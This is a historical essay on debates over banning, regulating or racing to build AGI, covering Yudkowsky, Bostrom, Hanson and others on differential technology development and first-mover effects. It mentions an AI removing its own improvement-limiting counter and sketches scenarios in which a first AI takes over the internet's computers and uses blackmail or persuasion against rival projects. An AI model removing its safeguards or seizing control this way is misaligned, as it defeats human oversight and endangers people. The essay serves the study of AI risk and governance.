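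This argument supports the view that a ban would eventually fail. Yudkowsky did not estimate when, but his figures allow a rough calculation. IBM had announced a supercomputer for 2005 that would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about a million times as many as a single chip in 2001. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so a single chip would need about 40 years to catch up if its speed doubled every two years. If AGI needed a machine of that size, a ban that stopped everyone except people with ordinary computers could last for decades. Networks of computers would shorten this, since Yudkowsky thought their combined power doubled in less than nine months, and a dissenting government with its own supercomputer could ignore the ban from the start. Still, a ban that lasted 30 years would be much better than one that lasted three, unless the extra years were harmful, as Yudkowsky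 believed.

### Rules that no court could check

Yudkowsky objected to regulation because he thought legislators would choose the wrong rules. Almost every proposal he had heard involved some unbreakable restraint like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and order it to obey them. He considered this approach dangerous because it treats the AI as an enemy to restrain. He wanted an AI that shared its makers' purpose and could correct mistakes in its own goals, but he expected lawmakers to see that ability as a loophole and forbid it.

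Yudkowsky argued that an expert review board would not solve the problem. A board could help only if some leading project understood the subject even less than the board did, and it would also impose its ideas on all the better projects. If a committee of distinguished scientists could not solve the problem of AI, he saw no reason to expect it to solve Friendliness.

Yudkowsky also thought a good theory would be impossible to enforce. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their own blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check this fairly easily, and with more effort could check whether an AI project used the design features Yudkowsky recommended. But nobody could verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves about the reasons they gave the AI for its goals, and he believed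 such self-deception could later cause the AI to reject those goals.

Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that can be changed without breaking the others. Programmers who understand the idea will try to follow it anyway, and the rest can be forced to write code that "looks modular, but probably isn't". He noted that AI research was already full of systems that were advertised as having the human brain's architecture but could not compete with an earthworm. He did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could objectively check. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing.

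In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who wanted AI regulated, said this reasoning made a fundamental error by neglecting politics. Yudkowsky, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), denied that government workers could look at a design and tell whether the AI's morality was safe. He added that nothing he could write would protect a project whose researchers did not understand the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

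Yudkowsky was asking a great deal of a law. Building codes save lives even though they don't guarantee that a house will stand. *Creating Friendly AI* recommends a safeguard that an inspector could probably check, a counter in every self-improving program that tracks its improvements. A program that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call its programmers if it made 50,000 in 24 hours, and it would shut down if the count reached 51,000. Yudkowsky called this makeshift and warned that an AI able to read its own code might remove it. But he also wrote that the programming was routine and that projects should install the counter even if they did nothing else. A law requiring it would have missed hidden projects and would not have made any AI Friendly, but by his reasoning it would have made the complying projects somewhat safer.

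### Failed bans and public panic

Yudkowsky expected that if a movement gained enough power to start banning AI, it would cripple the spread of Friendly AI theory among academics and drive all AI projects out of public view. It would also give the advantage to countries or factions less likely to have thought about Friendliness. A ban would slow AI research much more than computing, so whoever eventually built AGI would have more powerful machines and need less understanding. Even without a legal ban, an academic climate that treated AI research as irresponsible would make it more likely that the leading project belonged to "a fringe group, rogue state", or some other faction that cared less about safety.

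Yudkowsky also worried about public opinion. He thought public disapproval would most likely come from "a technophobic panic reaction", which would make governments much more likely to adopt unworkable policies. He also thought public misinformation had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time. He expressed the same concern in an email of 19 April to the journalist Declan McCullagh, published in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001), where he saw a good chance that the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity".

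Yudkowsky's fear of panic affected his advice to AI projects. If an AI began improving itself very quickly before its programmers were satisfied with its goals, he wanted them to ask it to pause while they caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent". How long they could safely take would depend partly on the public mood. Unless the public had grown used to the idea of the Singularity, he wanted the project to consult the institute's adviser on Friendliness and nobody else. He did not want to be told himself. Under this plan, a few programmers would make an extremely important decision without the public knowing, because he trusted their judgement more than the public's reaction.

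He conceded that public hostility might slow careless projects more than careful ones, but he considered this about the best argument in its favor. He cited no earlier technology for which public alarm had shifted research from careful groups to careless groups.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative was to choose the technology one likes and try to accelerate it, a policy he called "selective support". A ban does nothing until it has enough political power behind it. Yudkowsky argued that with selective support, even the first supporter does some good, and each new one adds to it.

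Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI should be accelerated so that it arrived before advanced nanotechnology. A Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology, for instance by designing defences and refusing to design weapons, whereas success with nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He also hoped that a sufficiently powerful AI might act as a "Sysop", an operating system for the solar system that prevented such dangers altogether.

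The institute planned to start its own AI project and persuade other projects to adopt its ideas. It also planned to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would advise those projects and could sign their confidentiality agreements. Yudkowsky could not sign them because he expected to lead the institute's own research. He gave commercial projects less demanding advice than the institute. He advised them to build each structural safety feature one step before the AI needed it, and to teach the AI the 10 per cent of moral content that would have 90 per cent of the effect.

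The institute was far from having the means to carry out these plans. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, an article for *Wired*, McCullagh (2001) reported that Yudkowsky was 21 and had told him the institute had no code and was begging for money to start writing some.

Yudkowsky's later exchange with Hibbard also raised a problem for the part of the plan that depended on persuasion. If written guidelines could make a project safe only when its researchers could have written them themselves, the institute could achieve little by spreading its paper. Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation. The institute's best remaining option was to build the AI itself.

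### Careful leaders and cheap safety

Yudkowsky argued against regulation on the grounds that the leading projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. This assumes that talent matters more than money, though he had listed that as an open question among his five quantities. It also assumes that researchers clever enough to build an AI will see the danger, but *Creating Friendly AI* gives an example of one who did not.

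Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could improve its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky had called it the best existing example of a self-improving AI. He thought there had been a tiny but real chance that it would improve itself explosively when Lenat first switched it on, and that Lenat had no safeguard if it did. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the possibility. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He expected later AI projects to do better because the ones closest to success would be trying to cause an intelligence explosion and would have thought about it, but he described this partly as a hope.

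He also expected safety to take little extra work. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. This estimate mattered to his argument because a careful project can win an open race only if care doesn't slow it down much.

Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate. In *aligning adds time*, a 2017 entry on the website Arbital, he compared a project that took every shortcut with one careful enough to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Given the same ideas and computers, he expected the careful project to take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He noted that NASA had written almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. In 2023, in the *Time* article quoted in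 *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that solving safety could take at least half as long as the 60-odd years that AI itself had taken.

If safety takes that long, careful people cannot count on winning. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Brainstorm of Things That Could Force an AI Team to Burn Their Lead*, less careful groups race ahead by default, and a careful group needs a lead of more than a year. That removes much of the 2001 case for leaving the matter to the leading researchers. It does not show that a ban would work, and a ban that only careful people obeyed would put them even further behind.

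### Whether advocates of a ban could plan for failure

Yudkowsky also made a psychological argument. He wrote that when people hear of a threat, they run the other way, even if it kills them and a slight change of course would be safer. He concluded that advocates of relinquishment were unlikely to plan for the possibility that AI would arrive despite their efforts. He added that they would not notice if those efforts favoured unfriendly AI, "nor are they likely to care".

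He offered no evidence about advocates beyond his reading of Joy, who had acknowledged how hard relinquishment would be. Leitl had asked for a delay with a purpose. When another list member asked what being ready meant, Leitl (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* that it meant making people less vulnerable. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that no previous advocate of regulation had been able to answer. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that he argued from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not from confidence. The challenge showed how vague the proposals were, but people who expect a policy to be imperfect can plan for its failure.

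In his *Plan to Singularity* of 2000, Yudkowsky had advised his supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any that succeeded. He told them to keep copies of their work in several other countries and be prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. In case of a complete ban, which he thought unlikely in the United States, they should be ready to go underground, with anonymous programmers exchanging encrypted code. He hoped that legislators might decide against a ban if they knew the project would move abroad.

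He soon set the plan aside but kept it as a fallback in case self-improving AI proved harder to build than he expected. His prediction that somebody would defy a ban was well informed, since he had been preparing to defy one himself. His preparations also show that whether a ban failed would have depended partly on people who understood the danger and could have chosen to obey.

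## Changing the order of technologies instead of banning them (2002)

Yudkowsky's policy of selective support meant speeding up the technologies one likes. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, arrived at a similar policy at about the same time, but he also wanted to slow the technologies he feared. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed these risks and then asked what anyone could do about them. He had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Bill Joy for comments or discussion.

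Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely sudden disaster, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and, in fourth place, a badly programmed superintelligence.

### Bans that can leak and bans that cannot

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. He wrote that a ban would be extremely hard to make "100% watertight" because the world had many independent powers and relatively little surveillance, and some technologies needed no rare materials or large factories.

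An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, because a factory that breaks it does only a little extra damage. But if the banned product is a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Suppose 100 groups are able to break a ban and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. On average, one group will break it. With ozone-destroying chemicals, the world would still avoid about 99 per cent of the harm. With the nanobot, the chance that at least one group breaks the ban is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even if each group's chance were only 0.1 per cent, the overall risk would be nearly 10 per cent.

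For the same reason, Bostrom doubted that national laws would bring safety if most countries passed them but a few less scrupulous ones carried on. He added that it might be infeasible to bribe every irresponsible country into a treaty, even one that would benefit everybody. A country whose signature is essential can keep demanding more.

Bostrom did not examine the record of past bans, but Sandberg later reviewed many of them in *Differential Technology Development* and found that none had been completely effective. He concluded that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. The United States failed to contain advanced encryption in the 1990s partly because code is easy to copy, while a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has had wide support, and there has been little interest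 in the weapons. AI is much more like encryption than like laser weapons. But Sandberg also found that bans affect research on a technology more than its use, because most researchers work openly in organisations that obey the law. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, though people continued to make and take them. This is evidence that a ban could have slowed work on AGI even if some people evaded it.

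Elsewhere in his paper, Bostrom was less sure that technology must advance. He noted that progress had stalled or reversed in many places, and thought a world government with advanced surveillance or mind control might stop it for good, which he counted as an existential disaster. So his doubts about bans applied to a world of competing states.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

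Bostrom argued that people could still affect how fast technologies developed, and perhaps the order in which they arrived. He called his policy *differential technological development*, and defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to accelerate beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". The policy calls for both, so someone who funds vaccines but does nothing to delay engineered germs is following only part of it. Bostrom restated the definition in 2014.

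In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive capabilities, since a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. He considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it, in which case it was an advantage because it increased that country's lead over potential enemies.

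Slowing a technology is a more modest aim than banning it. Delaying a lethal replicator by five years is enough if the defence is ready in four, whereas a ban fails the first time someone breaks it. Imperfect treaties, secrecy and limits on funding could therefore be useful even though none would last. Bostrom did not work out which of these measures might slow AI, because he wanted superintelligence to come early.

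Sandberg preferred to focus on speeding up protective technologies, partly because researchers resist funding cuts and welcome new money. He estimated that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had each brought their goals forward by at least a decade, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In a more peaceful example, early support for solar power made its later growth cheaper, because the price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped doubled.

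### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did. If it came early, it could advise on policy and help reduce many other risks. It would also speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human mind from a brain into a computer, and some people might want the first superintelligence to be such an upload.

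In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) compared the risks of developing nanotechnology before superintelligence with those of the reverse order. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it and then face superintelligence as well, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology altogether. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk. In "Astronomical Waste", published the same year, he had argued that even a very long delay was worthwhile if it made success more likely, so his call for haste depended on haste being safer.

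Yudkowsky had been making a similar argument with more alarm. In *Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". He thought that if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010 and AI by about 2020, and the world would end in a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted to design space stations where a small part of humanity could survive. His more careful argument in *Creating Friendly AI* depended on which technology would do more to make the other safe. He believed AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point".

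He repeated the argument in 2008, in the book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He doubited that nanotechnologists could build shields before weapons, because defence usually takes more sophistication than attack. Guns, for example, came centuries before bulletproof vests. He also expected nanotechnology to produce enormously powerful computers. He had argued in 2001 that such computers would make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. If he was right, letting nanotechnology come first would increase the danger from AI.

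The forecasts that made this seem urgent have held up poorly. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. The post then multiplies a tiny invented probability by an enormous number of future lives and concludes that donors should spend unlimited sums on Friendly AI. Its criticism weakens the argument for hurrying AI more than the argument about which technology should come first, which doesn't depend on a date. But if nanotechnology is unlikely to arrive first anyway, hurrying AI gains very little.

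### An illustration of the two orders

Humanity has to survive both superintelligence and nanotechnology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 20 per cent risk. A safe superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent, but nanotechnology would not change the risk from superintelligence.

- If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of survival is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, so the total risk is 44 per cent.
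- If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, so the total risk is 31.4 per cent.

Both calculations use the same 0.70 chance of surviving superintelligence, so changing it to 0.95 or 0.10 would change the totals but not the preferred order. In this simple version, Yudkowsky was right that it does not matter which technology is more dangerous in itself.

It does matter if the risk from superintelligence depends on when it arrives. Let *a*₁ be that risk if superintelligence comes first and *a*₂ the risk if it comes second. Let *n* be the risk from nanotechnology alone, and *m* what remains of it once a safe superintelligence exists. Superintelligence should come first when

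(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *m*) > (1 − *a*₂) × (1 − *n*).

The table keeps the other figures the same and changes only *a*₂.

| Risk from superintelligence if it comes second | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.4% | 52% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 44% |
| 20% | 31.4% | 36% |
| 14.25% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 28% |

The preferred order reverses if waiting cuts the risk from superintelligence to less than 14.25 per cent, a little under half its original level. It can also reverse if superintelligence protects against nanotechnology less than expected. With *a*₂ at 20 per cent, superintelligence should come first only if it would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to below about 8.6 per cent.

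Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared what each technology would do for the other, but they did not estimate how much safer AI might become if researchers had more years to work on safety. Yudkowsky's point about powerful computers suggests that waiting could raise the risk from AI, making *a*₂ larger than *a*₁, while progress in safety research would lower it. The argument for developing AI first depends on which effect is stronger.

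A short delay may not change the order. Suppose nanotechnology would certainly come second without a delay, and a year's delay cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30 to 29 per cent whichever comes first. With the same figures for nanotechnology, the delay lowers the total risk as long as it creates less than about a 7.7 per cent chance that nanotechnology will overtake AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers. It argues that AI is probably the most dangerous of the coming technologies, so another year of delay might reduce the total risk even if nobody could slow the others. A delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise, because the other technologies would arrive in the meantime. Slowing all the dangerous technologies together would avoid that problem, but might be difficult to coordinate.

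### Force against a state that refuses

Despite his pessimism about bans, Bostrom thought states might sometimes have to impose rules on a technology by force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures with atomic precision. In this scenario, plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, a reliable defence is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have their own assemblers. Bostrom thought someone would eventually release a replicator and destroy the biosphere unless states stopped assemblers from spreading until defences were ready.

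He wanted states to temporarily restrict and thoroughly monitor the uses of assemblers, which would not require a complete ban. Countries that refused to join would face pressure and, if persuasion failed, force or the threat of force. He argued that a state which went ahead without adequate regulation was committing an act of aggression that endangered the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. He thought an attack should go no further than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards. He wanted the public to consider such cases in advance, because democracies would find it hard to act before a disaster and might not get a chance to act after one.

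This is hard to reconcile with his argument about bans. If nanotechnology needs no rare materials or large factories, a coalition could bomb the laboratories of a state that openly refused but might never find a hidden laboratory. The difficulty is smaller because Bostrom's restrictions only had to hold until the defences were ready. Temporary restrictions could also allow more time for AI safety work, but he developed the case for force only for nanotechnology. He also wanted to promote surveillance, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. He evidently expected that states might eventually be able to police technologies they could not police in 2002.

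### Whether anyone can tell which technologies protect

The main objection to Bostrom's policy is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will protect people. Sandberg mentions that Hiram Maxim said the machine gun he invented would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

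Bostrom's paper also describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Somebody choosing which research to accelerate could easily have judged the original project harmless.

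Bostrom gave a partial reply in a footnote. He conceded that intelligence enhancement could help evil people and that dictators could use surveillance, but he wrote that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by" and thought both technologies were still very much worth promoting. For surveillance, he favoured the writer David Brin's proposal that the public should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. This answers people who reject any technology with a harmful use, but it leaves open how to weigh the harms against the benefits beforehand.

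A better reply, also available in 2002, is that some cases are fairly clear. It is hard to kill many people with protective clothing or a diagnostic test, and a biological weapon has little other use. Sandberg later argued that danger is easier to foresee when it comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell that they would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

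Sandberg thought such judgements were least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are often indirect and mixed. This is a serious problem for classing superintelligence as protective, and he described the case for developing it before nanotechnology as still widely debated. Bostrom's reasons for wanting superintelligence early apply only if it has good goals, and funding AI research in general could also speed up the arrival of a superintelligence with bad ones.

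## The argument that AI could not be policed like uranium (2006–2010)

Yudkowsky returned to the subject of controls in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He had a draft in August 2006, and it appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In 2001 he had argued that growing computing power would eventually defeat any ban. He now added a comparison with nuclear materials and sorted possible policies by how many people would have to cooperate for each to work.

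### Uranium, wristwatches and supercomputers

Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium. Both are scarce, and enriching uranium takes large installations that are hard to hide. Yudkowsky wrote that the raw materials for AI, by contrast, were already everywhere, in people's wristwatches, mobile phones and dishwashers, and that the world was separated from dangerous AI "only by missing knowledge".

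Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that enriched uranium had powered cars and ships worldwide before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Each lump of fuel would have been subcritical (too small to sustain a chain reaction), so drivers would have had no reason to fear it. After Szilard's discovery, anyone who understood it could have tried to make a bomb by collecting enough fuel, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have had to remove the uranium from every vehicle. He admitted that the metaphor might be over-dramatic.

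The comparison assumes that ordinary computers are enough to build AGI. Granite contains uranium, but inspectors ignore it because the concentration is far too low to be useful. If AGI needed a thousand times the computing power of the largest machine in 2008, they could ignore ordinary chips, such as those in dishwashers, for the same reason.

Yudkowsky replied, as he had argued in 2001, that better computers reduce the understanding researchers need, so AGI had no fixed hardware requirement. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding and a vast amount of brute force. A brilliant project might therefore succeed with a modest computer, while a mediocre project would need an enormous one. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which is fixed by physics, the amount of computing needed for an AGI would depend on what researchers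 had learned, which an inspector could not know in advance.

He was lukewarm about controls on supercomputers. He could imagine regulators controlling a small set of extremely expensive machines, but he would not rely on this to prevent AI forever, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He doubted the benefit and expected the whole AI community to fight such a proposal. If it passed anyway, he would not put much effort into opposing it, because he did not expect the people building Friendly AI to need supercomputers.

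That last remark supports controls more than Yudkowsky acknowledged. He still thought more computing power did nothing to make AI Friendly, so he counted any technology that increased computing power as a net negative. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If only careless projects needed the biggest computers, limiting those computers would mostly slow careless projects. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion. He placed the burden on advocates of controls to prove that the benefit of restricting computers would outweigh the harm of leaving the remaining ones in the hands of outlaws.

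*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, examines the factories that make the chips. Advanced factories are very expensive, the industry is extremely centralised, and states could regulate or even attack the plants, though terrorists probably could not. The essay concludes that regulating chip factories globally could delay brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into a computer, which would need enormous computing power. This is a good reply to the point about wristwatches. If every car contained enriched uranium, the material would be hard to control, but a government could still close the enrichment plants. Regulating chip factories would leave existing computers in use, so it would work only if AGI needed more power than they could supply. AI's present dependence on scarce chips has made this possibility much more important than it seemed in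 2008.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing risk into three kinds. A *unanimous* strategy fails catastrophically if even one person or small group refuses to cooperate. A *majoritarian* strategy needs cooperation from most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the countries in the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

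He then placed the possible policies towards a technology in these categories:

| Policy | Kind of strategy | Yudkowsky's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a desirable technology | Local | Ordinarily the most plausible |
| Slow down a dangerous technology | Majoritarian | Difficult, but sometimes workable over decades |
| Halt or relinquish a technology | Usually unanimous | Impossible |

A majoritarian strategy requires a movement that grows over many years and defeats its political opponents. Yudkowsky warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded, not the far larger number that failed. He told readers not to bother unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to the effort, and added that one life would not be enough. He thought raising $100 million, though not easy, was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

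He gave no figures for his claim that unanimous strategies are unworkable, but a simple calculation about the nanobot ban shows why he might have thought so. If *n* actors each independently have a probability *p* of breaking a ban, the chance that nobody breaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Chance that nobody defects, at 1% each | Chance that nobody defects, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
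| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The ban needs every actor to comply, so with 200 actors who are each 99 per cent reliable, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of holding. A majoritarian strategy, which needs only most actors to comply, is far more robust. Even if each had a 30 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that half or more would defect is below one in a million.

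The figures depend on what counts as a defection. Many groups might break a ban without being able to build AGI. If only one defector in ten could succeed, each actor's chance of a fatal breach falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the ban's chance of holding rises from 13 to 82 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently, but countries watch one another and tend to keep or abandon agreements together. Suppose mutual inspection has a 50 per cent chance of preventing all defections, and each actor has a 2 per cent chance of defecting if it fails. Each actor's average chance of defecting is still 1 per cent, but the ban now holds about 51 per cent of the time. Arms-control treaties use verification partly to create this kind of dependence.

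Yudkowsky thought that whether a majoritarian strategy could work depended on the nature of AI, not on anyone's choice. Such a strategy would be enough if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself, and if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Laws could then help, even without preventing every mistake, by requiring researchers to report how they made their systems Friendly or by penalising those whose AIs caused harm. This view of regulation was more favourable than the one he had taken in 2001, but it applied only if those conditions held, which he considered unlikely.

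In the worst case he described, one AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more. People would then be doomed. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, and was glad that such a balance of abilities seemed unlikely. AIs with a built-in limit on their ability would not help either, unless they could defeat or prevent AIs without one.

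### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky expected the first powerful AI to decide the outcome for everyone, which he called a *first-mover effect*. This requires that the first AI past some threshold be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. If it is Friendly, it must be able to prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm, or protect people in some other way.

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1, so although the physicists piled up their uranium slowly and steadily, the reaction changed abruptly. At a *k* of 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons did not emerge several seconds late, it would have doubled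 every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement in an AI might behave similarly. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, a single improvement sets off a chain of about 1,667 improvements, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), and then stops. At 1.0006, the expected chain never ends.

Crossing this threshold was only one way for an AI to become a first mover. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, one AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and disables the rival's research. In a third, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps other AIs out, then uses economic power, blackmail or persuasion to stop other projects from catching up. He also pointed to humans, who were only slightly ahead of their ape relatives and ended up with all the technology.

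If this is right, somebody needs to get Friendly AI right only "in one place and one time", which a single group could in principle do. But that group has to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky's strategy was to make the first AI Friendly. He thought this was sensible even if AI improved slowly, because a strategy designed for fast improvement would also work for slow, as a bridge built for trucks also carries cars. If AI did improve slowly, he hoped people could switch to making most AIs Friendly.

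The local plan depends on other people more than its name suggests, because the careful group has to beat every careless project that could build AGI. Suppose there are 200 such projects, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being ready by the time the careful group finishes. The chance that none is ready is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, as in the calculation for the ban. The careful group has the advantage that it needs to win only once, while a ban must hold year after year. But the arithmetic that makes a halt look hopeless also applies to the race, unless the careful group is much faster than its rivals.

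Some readers accepted the first-mover effect without accepting Yudkowsky's account of it. A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) on the blog Bayesian Investor called his claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but judged that his argument needed only an important advantage for the first mover, which depended only weakly on speed. In 2010 Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher from the Extropians list, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but had found no clear argument that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve explosively and end in disaster, and had to piece one together himself.

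Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, began arguing against the institute's plan in 2004 and repeated his objections in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) and the discussion that followed. He doubted that a small team working quickly and in secret could trust its own checks. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole field to check, and learned years later that an assumption was wrong. Friendly AI was a harder and much less well understood problem. Dai thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had not come close to working, because otherwise the institute might well have destroyed the world. His objection would apply even without competitors, and the first-mover effect strengthens it because a first mover gets no second attempt.

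### Robin Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, challenged the first-mover effect at the greatest length. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and MIRI later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson expected progress in AI to be spread across many projects. He thought most innovation consists of many small improvements, which other firms copy, buy or build on, so the leader seldom gets very far ahead. He thought the same would apply to AI, because systems that followed common standards could exchange useful parts and knowledge, and would outcompete a system that had to develop everything alone. A single project would then be unlikely to grow from obscurity to world domination before others could react. He also worried about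 the effect of treating a new technology as a total war, in which each side sees every rival as an enemy and refuses to cooperate.

Yudkowsky replied in *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, a post of 3 December 2008, that trade between AI projects would be much harder than trade between firms. AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned, he argued, so a project's gains would tend to stay inside it. He also thought economic history was a poor guide, because people had never been able to redesign their own brains. Once an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements, a project's small lead might grow faster than competitors could copy its advances.

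Hanson had better evidence about how technologies usually spread. Yudkowsky had a reason to think AI might be an exception, but no example of a self-improving AI to show that it was. Their disagreement over incompatible designs was about how quickly ordinary AI projects could learn from one another, so events could settle it without an intelligence explosion.

If Hanson is right, a complete halt is harder to achieve but less necessary. Progress spread over many projects is difficult to stop, but a single project that breaks the rules is less likely to be fatal, so rules that most people follow might be enough. Hanson did not conclude that governments should restrict AI. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was still too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources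 for other things in the meantime.

### The institute's summary of 2010

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had shortened the case against a ban to a few lines. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered Bill Joy in one sentence, saying a treaty would be "difficult to enforce", and added that the institute's primary approach had "thus" been to promote Friendly AI.

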